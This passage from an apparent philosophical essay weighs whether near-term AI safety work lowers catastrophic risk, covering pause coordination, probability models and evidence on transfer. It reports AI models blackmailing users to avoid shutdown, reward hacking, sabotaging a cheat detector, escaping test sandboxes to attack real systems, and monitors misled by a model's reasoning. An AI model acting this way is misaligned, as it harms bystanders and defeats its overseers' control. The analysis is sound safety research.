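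Svarc also examines the evidence that Cappelen and colleagues give about existing methods. They cite a paper on goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns an unintended goal even though its training feedback was correct. In one example, a model asks the user a needless question before doing a sum. Many of the examples were built on purpose, and the paper warns that they reveal little about how often the problem occurs in practice. Cappelen and colleagues also use a list of cases from DeepMind, but about half of these are older than the feedback method they are meant to discredit. On the last objection, Svarc replies that even if companies have little use for indifferent AI, they have less use for AI that wants to destroy their customers.

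His criticisms of the evidence seem right, and he acknowledges that more worrying examples exist. But he concludes only that the objections don't make it unreasonable to be at least 90% confident in alignment, which leaves plenty of room for alignment to fail. His conclusion also doesn't support the claim that the other routes are hopeless, which the argument by elimination needs. If alignment were very likely to succeed anyway, extra work on it would reduce risk by less.

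Vredenburgh replies with a different objection, that the list of routes may not cover every catastrophe. She draws on Kasirzadeh's idea of accumulative risk and compares it to a banking crisis. Banks can reduce their reserves for years without trouble because a bank that runs short can borrow from another. But reserves can eventually get so low that one shock brings down the system. AI that never gets beyond a technical plateau could still weaken society in this way. Perfectly aligned systems could too, if each did what its owner asked and nobody paid attention to the total effect. Vredenburgh recommends something like central banks' stress tests, which estimate how well the whole system would withstand a shock.

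### What each route would have people do

If there is a technical plateau, nobody needs to prevent a takeover, and Cappelen and colleagues say that safety research should deal with less dramatic harms such as malfunctions and misinformation. Much near-term engineering safety work fits this description. So even if we rely on a plateau, the one route that depends on no safety work, there are near-term reasons to do much of the work that people defend with the long-run case.

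A ban calls for political work. Cappelen and colleagues think accidents are the most plausible way to get one, so they want people to be ready to turn an accident into support for a ban. They note that preventing the accident might also prevent the ban. Vredenburgh objects that a regulator who allowed an accident for this purpose would be using its victims merely as a means.

The alignment route supports cooperating with AI as well as research on giving it the right goals. AI systems that don't care about people might still live peacefully with humans who treated them as partners and gave them rights, whereas trying to dominate these systems could start a fight. Cappelen and colleagues also suggest investing in the space industry, so that people and AI systems would have less reason to compete for the Earth's resources. Lawyers and rocket engineers could do much of this work without improving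 any present AI system.

Oversight calls for better ways to detect and disable dangerous systems. This could conflict with cooperation, since a system that expects people to disable it has a reason to resist them. Work on one route can therefore reduce another's chance of success.

### Multiplying the chances of failure

Cappelen and colleagues treat the four routes as layers of protection, all of which have to fail for humanity to be destroyed. If f₁ to f₄ are the probabilities that a plateau, a ban, alignment and oversight fail, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier layers have already failed, then

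P(doom) = f₁ × f₂ × f₃ × f₄.

They compare this to tossing up to four coins, any of which can save humanity by landing heads. If each of the four layers has a 50% chance of failing, the probability of doom is 6.25%. Making one layer ten percentage points more likely to succeed reduces that to 5%.

Small disagreements about the layers produce large disagreements about the total probability of doom. Someone who gives each of the four layers a 10% chance of success gets a probability of about 66%, while someone who gives each a 90% chance gets one in ten thousand. An optimist who sees a 20% chance that neither a plateau nor a ban will stop powerful AI must give alignment and oversight together at least a 75% chance of success to keep the probability of doom at or below 5%.

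Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a plateau has a 90% chance of failing, a ban 90%, alignment 50% and oversight 80%. Under the formula, the probability of doom is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 32.4%. Alignment looks by far the most likely route to succeed. Raising its chance of success by ten percentage points lowers the probability of doom by 6.5 points, while the same improvement to a ban lowers it by only 3.6. But if the same money could raise a ban's chance of success by twenty points, the probability of doom would fall by 7.2 points, making the ban the better investment.

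This happens because doom falls in proportion to the failure rate of the layer that someone improves. Cutting alignment's failure rate from 50% to 40% removes a fifth of the risk, so g, the share of the risk that the work removes if it carries over completely, is 20%. Work on a ban would have to cut the ban's failure rate from 90% to 72% to remove as much. When two projects would each improve their layer by the same number of points, the one on the route more likely to succeed removes more risk, which is an argument for alignment. But a funder can't tell from the starting figures how many points the money will buy, because that depends on how difficult the work is and how many people are already doing it.

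The argument by elimination avoids this comparison by assuming that a ban will fail whatever anyone does. In the formula, f₂ would be 1 and nobody could lower it, so political work towards a ban would be worthless. People usually defend this assumption by saying that rival companies and countries could never agree to hold back.

### Could rivals agree to slow down?

In 2023 the evidence seemed to support this argument. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called for a six-month pause in training the largest models. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no company paused. By the summer of 2026, however, some of the companies were asking for a way to slow down.

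In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing development of the most capable AI. It expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It said this would be difficult to arrange because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and a developer that secretly continued could take the lead. Countries have verified arms agreements such as the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, but building the inspection systems and trust took decades. One company could stop alone immediately, but Anthropic thought this would mostly change which company was in the lead.

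Some readers suspected other motives. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that the company had reportedly filed to go public only days earlier, at a valuation of nearly a trillion dollars. A company near the front could benefit from an agreement that kept its rivals behind. This conflict of interest is a reason to want outside inspectors, but it doesn't show that an agreement would be impossible.

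On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI might soon speed up its own development beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it, and that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask any company to slow down immediately (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it. A week later, US congressman Josh Gottheimer endorsed the statement, and his office put the number of signatures at more than 1,300 (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI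 Innovation*, 2026).

An early count reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* found that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, along with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of those at Google and its AI division DeepMind. Both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement as companies, however, and Mowshowitz thinks it won wide support because people could sign without agreeing on how large the danger was or whether the time to act had come. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction, thought this made the statement too weak. He wrote that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it at once. He also saw little use in security measures and oversight once machines were improving themselves.

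Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect, although both would prefer that neither had. If that describes the AI race, a company would want to keep going even if it knew that all its rivals had stopped. Anthropic says it would probably stop in that case. If it means this, and its rivals feel the same, their position is closer to an assurance game, in which each player wants to cooperate as long as the others do. The companies would then mainly need proof of what the others are doing, which the statement asks governments to help provide. If they are only saying what sounds responsible, they would also need penalties for cheating. Axios reports that a lot of money is at stake, with roughly 40% of the US stock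 market tied to expectations about AI.

In *An easy coordination problem?*, AI researcher Katja Grace (2026) had already questioned whether coordination was so difficult. She observes that Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk are among the people racing to build AI while warning of disaster. She asks what exactly would stop four such powerful people from agreeing to pause and working out the details, including an approach to China's leader. Her short post doesn't show that they could succeed, but people who call an agreement impossible ought to be able to name the obstacle, and they often don't.

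American competition law is one obstacle to a coordinated pause. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) explains that when competitors agree to supply less of a product, courts usually condemn the agreement without considering the reasons for it. He discusses a proposal in which developers test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it, and other developers pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the problem. The legal risk is low if each company decides for itself, high if they sign a formal agreement, and somewhat lower than that if each makes a separate contract with the same independent auditor. The commitments and inspections that would make a pause reliable would also help to prove in court that the companies had made an illegal agreement.

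Appealing to safety might not help, because the US Supreme Court once rejected an engineering association's claim that competition on price would endanger the public. Felstead notes that a court might treat AI differently, but a company's lawyers would have to advise it to risk years of litigation and triple damages. His earlier paper, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025), argues more broadly that fear of such cases may deter companies even from safety cooperation that clearly does good. Governments can remove this obstacle. Competition authorities could publish guidance on when a pause would be acceptable, or Congress could require developers to stop at specified danger levels, so that those who stopped would be obeying the law, not conspiring.

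In September, American state lawmakers called on all the leading developers to set up a pacing framework immediately, without waiting for a new law. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they asked the companies to negotiate the framework jointly and let third parties verify it. They said this should not replace government action, but that AI was probably moving faster than governments could. According to Felstead's analysis, a binding agreement of this kind would carry the greatest legal risk.

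National governments have sent mixed signals. Nolan reports that the Trump administration forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks in 2026 and made OpenAI delay the full release of another, so the US government can evidently hold back a powerful system. Concern about catastrophic risk put AI at the top of the agenda for a meeting between Donald Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). By then the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies had made new commitments to a slowdown, which a panel of experts assessed in the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026). But Trump later wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts this position even with Xi's.

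The events of 2026 make it hard to claim that coordination is impossible. But they don't show that it is likely, since statements are easy to make and no group of rival companies has yet stopped training together under inspection. OpenAI did pause some of its own training, but a company can do that without anyone else's agreement.

Most of these proposals also differ from the ban that Cappelen and colleagues describe, which would have to last for thousands of years. The companies want the option to slow down temporarily. A temporary pause can reduce the risk by giving researchers longer to work on alignment and oversight. In the illustration above, suppose there is a 25% chance of a pause long enough to cut alignment's failure rate from 50% to 30%. The average failure rate then falls to 45%, and the probability of doom falls from 32.4% to 29.2%, even though a permanent ban is no more likely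 than before. Political work can therefore be worthwhile even if a lasting ban is hopeless.

### The opposite conclusion from pessimism about alignment

Some of the people most pessimistic about alignment think a halt is the only acceptable answer. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who work at the same institute as Soares, propose a treaty led by the United States and China. They start from the premise that developers are not on track to solve alignment before someone builds superintelligence. Training sets the numbers inside a model automatically, so developers can't simply write in the goals they want. They also can't reliably stop present models from lying to users or cheating on tasks, which should be much easier than aligning a superintelligence.

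Their treaty would prohibit training a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, and would require approval and monitoring for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Several existing models are already above the upper limit, including DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. People could keep using existing models. Inspectors would monitor any collection of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about half a million dollars in 2025.

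The treaty would also restrict research, which Scher and colleagues admit is normally a bad idea. They think it is necessary because better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take about 4 × 10²¹ in five years, and its developer would no longer need approval. If the trend continued, inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers.

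Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan would sacrifice useful AI and give governments powers they could abuse, and that the political will for it doesn't exist. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They therefore suggest starting with smaller measures to build trust and having the full treaty ready in case governments become more alarmed.

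Someone who works on alignment may say that the technical problem has to be solved because a halt is politically unrealistic. Scher and colleagues argue for a halt on the opposite grounds, saying that the technical problem can't be solved in time and so the politics have to change. Both give good reasons for thinking that the other route is difficult, but neither shows that effort there would achieve nothing.

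They may also be too pessimistic about how much AI itself could help. Anthropic had Claude agents work on an open problem in safety research, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers measured how much of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's best was closed. Two people closed 23% of it in about a week, and the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work. However, the problem had a clear score, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models. Scher and colleagues say that hoping AI will do alignment research is an irresponsible gamble, because early systems might not be able to solve the problem or might not be trustworthy enough to try.

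Alignment research would still be necessary with the halt in place. The conditions that Scher and colleagues suggest for lifting it include years of success in the alignment field and a consensus that the field's methods work on superintelligence. They disagree with many alignment researchers more about what has to happen first than about whether the problem needs solving.

### Necessary, sufficient and best at the margin

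The phrase "the only viable route" can mean that alignment is necessary for humanity's survival, that it is sufficient, or that it is the best use of the next pound or hour of work. People who use the argument by elimination often argue that alignment is necessary and then conclude that the money should go to it. But if alignment will take twenty years and superintelligence is five years away, buying time might be worth more than hiring another alignment researcher, even if alignment is necessary in the end.

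Alignment may be the best place for extra work even if it isn't necessary. In the illustration, oversight still has a one in five chance of saving humanity if alignment fails, but raising alignment's chance of success by ten percentage points improves humanity's odds more than raising any other route's by the same amount. A funder who believes those figures, and who thinks each of these improvements would cost about the same, should fund alignment. This argument is better than arguing by elimination because it doesn't require the other routes to be hopeless.

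Alignment is also not enough to prevent every catastrophe, since it stops neither misuse nor the slow loss of control that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes. The four routes mainly concern machines that would destroy humanity for their own purposes, so a funder more worried about misuse or accumulative harm can't rely on the argument.

Even a sound argument for alignment would not by itself support near-term engineering safety. It would weaken the long-run case for oversight tools such as the anomaly detector, because one of its premises is that oversight will fail. Work on alignment could mean developing a theory of how goals form in machines that nobody has built, or drafting laws that give AI systems rights. It could also mean training today's assistants to follow instructions, but that training uses the feedback method that Cappelen and colleagues doubt will work on much more powerful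 systems.

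## Do methods tested on present systems carry over?

Training an assistant to follow instructions makes it more useful whatever happens later. The long-run case adds a reason to do it only if some of the benefit carries over to the much more capable systems that could cause a catastrophe. This carryover is the third premise of the inference, and t in the formula.

Safety work on present systems could help with later ones in three ways. A method might still work on later systems. An experiment might reveal something general about how AI systems learn, even if nobody uses the method again. Or safer present systems might become tools for the research needed to make later systems safe.

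### What has to stay constant

A safety method relies on particular features of the systems it was built for. Learning from human feedback relies on people being able to tell a good answer from a bad one. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning relies on the model working things out in words, and on those words matching what it does. These features can disappear simply because systems become more capable. For example, few of the people who can judge a model's recipe could judge its design for a new computer chip.

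If a method had a 90% chance of surviving each new generation of models, its chance of surviving five generations would be 59%, and ten generations 35%. These figures are too pessimistic if researchers can see when a method fails and repair it. Many near-term failures are easy to see, such as a car missing a stop sign. But if a hostile AI has learned to fool a detector, the detector gives the same reading as it would if there were nothing to find.

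General findings can survive bigger changes in AI systems, because the cause has to stay the same but the exact measurements don't. Suppose that rewarding a model for cheating on programming tests also makes it dishonest elsewhere, because of the way neural networks learn. Developers of a much stronger network would then have a reason not to reward cheating, even if every test and remedy from 2026 were useless to them. But it is hard to know whether the explanation is right, because the same result could come from a quirk of one model or its training text. Repeating the experiment on models of several sizes helps, since an effect that grows with size is more likely to matter later than one that fades.

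If present AI is trustworthy, researchers could use it to help design safeguards for dangerous systems that work on completely different principles. But the AI has to be good at safety research and honest about its results, people have to be able to check those results, and all of this has to happen before the dangerous systems arrive.

### Christiano and Casper on present applications

Christiano, who disagreed with Critch about the value of alignment research, thinks that present systems are useful test beds. They often do things their designers didn't want, so researchers can try alignment methods on them and see what goes wrong. This work may help prevent an AI takeover later. But in 2022 he argued that alignment is distinct from its present uses. Companies were using it to make chatbots cautious and inoffensive, and he didn't want people who disliked those chatbots to turn against alignment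 research in general.

Stephen Casper, another AI safety researcher, called his response "a reply but not an objection". He accepted what Christiano had said about chatbots but wanted much more emphasis on the connection with present problems. He found it very hard to imagine anyone making today's AI go well without developing tools and rules that would also help when the stakes are higher. For example, safe self-driving cars would need robustness and anomaly detection, and good recommendation systems would need ways to infer what people truly want rather than what they seem to want. Casper also thought working on present harms would win allies, since many critics of the field care about those harms.

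Their disagreement became clearer when they discussed anomaly detection. Christiano was working on a form of it, but not the form that prevents car crashes, and he thought that anyone who judged his research by its use for cars would find many of his technical decisions very strange. He worried that an AI system might understand the world in concepts very unlike ours, and answer questions by predicting what a person would say instead of reporting what it knew. He also worried that it might recognise that people were evaluating it, and behave differently once it believed it was free to do as it liked. Neither is a serious problem for cars, because engineers can check whether there was a pedestrian in the road, and a car's driving system doesn't behave well just to pass a test.

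Casper still struggled to think of a tool that would find these faults and no others. He argued that any misaligned model has a bug, in the sense that some inputs make it do bad things. That is true, but for a deceptive system, the input that triggers the bad behaviour may be convincing evidence that nobody is testing it. Engineers can test a car in fog, but it is much harder to convince a clever system during a test that it is not being tested.

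Casper and Christiano both think near-term work can be a high priority for its own sake, and both want researchers to be clear about which problem they are trying to solve. Christiano also accepted that adversarial testing, in which researchers search for inputs that make a system misbehave, could plausibly help with both near-term problems and catastrophic risks. They disagree about how common this overlap is. Casper hoped that laws about AI weapons and discrimination would later help hold back dangerous systems, but Christiano expected catastrophic risks to need extremely different rules.

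Language models have become a better test bed than cars were for studying a system that knows when people are evaluating it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among the limits of its safety argument that the company's models may be aware of evaluations more often than the company believes. Christiano's worry now has a counterpart in products that people use, so present systems are more useful as test beds than they were when he and Casper wrote.

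### Staged tests and the incidents of 2026

Researchers often look for dangerous behaviour by staging situations that might provoke it. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe simulations in which models working as autonomous agents covertly changed code, helped users commit fraud and mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. In their earlier simulations, models blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down.

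Critics object that these tests look for threats imagined for superintelligence in systems that lack what those threats require. A scheming superintelligence would have to keep the same goal for months, while a present model may change its answer when someone rewords the question. Researchers who give a model two conflicting objectives force it to sacrifice one, so an alarming choice may show only that the model can reason through a fictional scenario. The critics would describe that choice as a failure of training rather than evidence that the model has goals of its own. They haven't shown by experiment that this interpretation is right, and testing it would require cases of misbehaviour that nobody scripted.

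On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) followed nine days later, and in September Anthropic published a much longer assessment that added a fourth incident. All four Anthropic incidents happened during exercises in which a model had to retrieve a secret piece of data from a target computer. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

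In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published three versions of a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of those systems to get into a security company's real database. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation.

Anthropic's researchers checked this explanation by rerunning the model from particular points in the record with altered evidence. When they made it clearer that the surroundings were real, the model mentioned possible harm more often but behaved much the same, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. They also showed separate copies of the model the same computer outputs without the earlier context, and these copies were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system. Anthropic concluded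 that the model had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that let it continue its task, a fault the company calls biased reasoning.

Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway. Because the company had the same name as the fictional target, the model assumed it was part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

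The UK's AI Security Institute saw similar behaviour in its own tests of Mythos 5, for which the institute had deliberately switched on internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations.

These incidents partly answer the objection, because nobody designed the exercises to tempt a model into attacking strangers, and the people affected were real. Critics can fairly point out that the exercises were still tests with a fictional story, and that Anthropic found no coordination between models, no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to avoid oversight. This looks much more like bad judgement than a plan to take power. But a model that mistakes reality for fiction can do damage, and a more capable model with the same fault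 could do more.

One possible cause of misbehaviour in present models may well persist in later ones. Developers train models largely in simulated settings, and Anthropic suggests that its models may have become too ready to conclude that they are in a simulation. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest behaviour by saying, correctly, that its surroundings were not real. If later developers also train in simulations, which is cheaper and safer than letting an untrained system act in the real world, they will have to deal with the same tendency.

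### How far the effects of training spread

Developers can't train a system on every situation it will meet, so any training method has to work in situations its examples don't cover. Several experiments have tested whether bad habits learned in training also carry over to new situations.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the code's supposed author never mentioned. On eight selected questions unrelated to programming, the retrained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, for example saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none. Training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. The cause therefore seems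 to have been what the examples implied about the author's intentions.

Developers don't usually train their products on sabotaged code, so this left open whether the effect could arise by accident. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), used coding tasks from the company's actual training. The researchers first gave a model information about ways to cheat on such tasks, such as making a program exit before the tests could report a failure. Cheating of this kind, called reward hacking, gets a high score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in other ways. When the researchers asked it to help write a tool for detecting reward hacking, it sabotaged the tool in 12% of attempts.

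Ordinary feedback training then made the model behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Someone who had tested it only by chatting would have thought the problem was solved. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting worked better. It still cheated, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%.

Anthropic found a similar spread while investigating the incidents of 2026. Its researchers built a simplified simulation of an attack on Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and data, based on an incident involving OpenAI's models. None of the eight ordinary Claude models tested carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 deliberately trained to reward hack did so in 38% of runs (error range roughly 26% to 52%).

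Training a model to behave well on one kind of task can also improve its behavior on others. Anthropic has training exercises in which the task is impossible and the model is rewarded only for accepting this and stopping. The researchers gave one copy of a partly trained Mythos 5 more of these exercises, then scored biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10. The partly trained model averaged about 5.2, the copy with more exercises about 2.8, and the released Mythos 5 about 4.1. Anthropic had left early versions of the exercises out of the released model's training, partly because of weak evidence that they made the model lazy, and now considers leaving them out a mistake.

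All these experiments support the general finding that rewarding a fault in one place can produce faults in others. This finding seems a good candidate to hold in later systems, since researchers have seen it in models from two companies, with different kinds of bad example. It is less certain that the remedies will carry over. Training on impossible tasks teaches a model to stop when it recognises that it should, and people can check that it did. Nobody has tested whether the lesson holds for a system that could gain a great deal by ignoring it and could hide having done so.

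### Weak supervisors and strong students

People may one day have to train AI systems whose work they can't judge. Researchers can't study that situation directly yet, but they can imitate it by having a weak model supervise a stronger one.

Burns and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They had a weak model label a set of examples, with all its mistakes, and trained a strong model on those labels. They then measured how much of the difference between the two models the training recovered:

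recovered share = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

Here the ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct labels. With a supervisor score of 60%, a ceiling of 90% and a student score of 75%, the training has recovered half the gap. Recovering any share above zero means the student has done better than its supervisor.

The students usually did better than their supervisors. When a model at about the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, with a technique that encouraged GPT-4 to trust its own confident answers, GPT-4 performed close to the level of GPT-3.5. But simple training on weak labels recovered only about 10% of the performance gap when the task was to predict which answers people would prefer, the task most like the training of real chatbots.

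Burns and colleagues also warned that their set-up differs from the real problem. A superhuman system may be very good at predicting human mistakes and so learn to copy them, whereas GPT-4 was not especially good at imitating a weak model's errors. GPT-4's training text also contained many examples of people doing the tasks in the test. A future system might have to do things that no one has written about, in which case weak supervision would have less existing knowledge to draw out.

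The Claude agents that closed 97% of the gap were working on this same problem, and their success suggests that present AI can help with safety research. But the methods they found already have trouble with full-sized models from the same period, so there is little reason to be confident that they would work on superintelligence.

### Safeguards that met a new model

The incidents were also an unplanned test of whether safeguards keep working from one model to the next. Anthropic says its checks before release did not reveal misalignment this severe. It had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real. It has now added such tests, and Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs.

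Newer models did better. Claude Opus 5 took such actions in 31% of runs and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%, which suggests that developers can reduce the fault once they know about it. But several older models had also done better, including Claude Opus 4.6 at 21% and Opus 4.7 at 22%, so anyone who predicted Mythos 5's conduct from theirs would have been badly wrong. The exact rates call for caution because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The models also took harmful actions only when they described their surroundings as at least partly fake, and in these tests they were right.

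Anthropic then checked which of its monitors would have caught the original incidents. One monitor reads the record of a model's work afterwards and looks mainly for sabotage. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions during the PyPI incident, because the model's written reasoning described the environment as simulated and the monitor accepted this. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the messages, actions and results, the monitor flagged about half. A monitor can therefore perform worse when it reads a model's reasoning if that reasoning is mistaken, even if the model isn't trying to deceive it.

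Other safeguards were effective. A new monitor that stops a model when it tries to leave its test environment caught these attempts reliably, and the filters on Anthropic's public products would have blocked the three incidents the company studied most closely. These safeguards are triggered by what a system does and don't depend on its explanation. That may help them keep working on future systems, but people must still be able to recognise a harmful action when they see one.

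The episode counts in favour of present work. Developers found a fault, traced part of its cause and made it less common within months. They could do this because the models left readable records and did not try to hide what they had done. This case fits Casper's argument that present problems yield useful tools. But in both of Christiano's problems, the records would be misleading.

### Why a good record is weak evidence

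Safety arguments for new models often rest on the record of earlier ones. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that its models have severe and widespread misalignment that nobody has noticed, partly because of its experience with previous models. It also cites its tests of the new models and its experience with training methods designed to produce bad behaviour. However, it acknowledges that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a security blogger, points out that the company had raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

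In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from the models was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

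The review was fairly light and relied only on the company's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto it but removed nothing. The review is still significant because limited capability is the one protection that is certain to disappear in the systems that the long-run case is about. If a system has done no harm only because it wasn't capable of it, its record is weak evidence about how a more capable system would behave.

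A clean record on present models is weak evidence that a company's training methods will keep working on much more capable ones. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that the methods will keep working. Present models are likely to behave well either way, so say the chance of a clean record is 95% if the methods will keep working and 85% if they won't. Seeing a clean record then raises the person's confidence from 80% to only about 82%. A record with serious incidents, which has a 5% chance if the methods will keep working and a 15% chance if they won't, would lower it to about 57%. We can therefore learn more from present failures than from present successes.

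More data from the same conditions doesn't help much in predicting what models would do under new ones. When Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs that models had reached the internet, it found the four known incidents and no others as serious. This is good evidence that such events were rare under the conditions in those transcripts, but it can't show what the models would do under conditions that never occurred, such as having a realistic chance of escaping human control.

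Better evidence comes from tests that should give different results for durable and fragile methods. Researchers can secretly give a model a bad goal and see whether another team finds it, or measure whether a safeguard weakens as models get stronger. Even then, companies may train models to do well on the tests. Cotra (2026) observes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether good scores on alignment benchmarks reflect a real improvement or a model that has learned to game them. She adds that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control.

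### Less distance to cover and less time to learn

The dangerous systems may not be far away. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, written for METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measure AI progress by time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time. Task length is the number of hours a skilled person would need. The time horizon was about one hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. METR estimates that it doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow tenfold in a year and a hundredfold in two.

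Fast progress makes some kinds of transfer more likely, because dangerous systems that arrive in two years will probably come from the same companies, run on similar hardware and be trained in similar ways. Researchers also see several new generations of models each year, so they can quickly find out whether a method is becoming less effective.

Fast progress brings dangerous systems sooner without making them less capable. At the present rate, a method that takes two years to go from first idea to general use would start on one kind of model and end up on models that handle tasks a hundred times longer. The designs could also change more in two years than they used to. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found capabilities at Anthropic had been advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate since October 2025, with an uncertainty range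 of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. At double the earlier rate, two years could bring roughly as much change as four did before.

Developers' learning from mistakes hasn't kept pace with model progress. The fourth incident in Anthropic's assessment happened in January 2026, and the company discovered it in August. In those seven months, time horizons would grow about fourfold at METR's rate, so the model was already old by the time anyone studied its fault. Someone who expects very short timelines should therefore prefer work that gives results in weeks or months, or findings that don't depend on one model, over methods that need years to mature.

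AI could shorten this delay if it became good at safety research. METR, which designs tests for dangerous abilities, asked models to design new ones, but its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They improve fastest at work that a computer can mark automatically, such as programming and mathematics, while much of the remaining work in safety is deciding what to measure and whether the measurement means anything.

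Relying on AI for that work also requires trusting it. The model that cheated in Anthropic's 2025 experiment sabotaged a tool for catching cheats, and some of the agents that Lynch and colleagues tested mislabelled transcripts to influence later results. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Near-term work on honesty and monitoring is directly relevant because researchers need honesty from the systems they are about to use.

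## How near-term safety work could raise long-run risk

Safety work on present systems can carry over to stronger ones and still do more harm than good if it speeds up their arrival or weakens people's response to them. The fourth premise of the inference is that such side effects do not cancel the gain. In the formula c × (r × g × t − s), s is the risk they add. One side effect is spillover, in which safety work changes how fast companies improve AI or customers adopt it. Safety work could also create misplaced confidence, or prevent accidents that would have frightened governments into a ban.

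Small side effects can cancel a project's benefit. With the earlier figures (r of 10%, g of 1% and t of 20%), the benefit inside the bracket is 0.02 percentage points. Suppose that every extra month before dangerous systems arrive lets researchers lower the risk by 0.1 points. A project that brought those systems forward by a week would then add about 0.023 points of risk, slightly more than it removed. Both effects are large for a single project, which will rarely speed up a whole industry by a week or remove 1% of the risk of catastrophe.

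### Safer products and faster adoption

Robustness, monitoring and training to follow instructions make AI products easier to trust, which helps them sell. A hospital, for example, won't buy a diagnostic program it doesn't trust. Developers can then spend the revenue on more powerful systems. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) suggest in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* that AI that seems safe will also attract more funding, and that faster progress could then bring the catastrophe forward.

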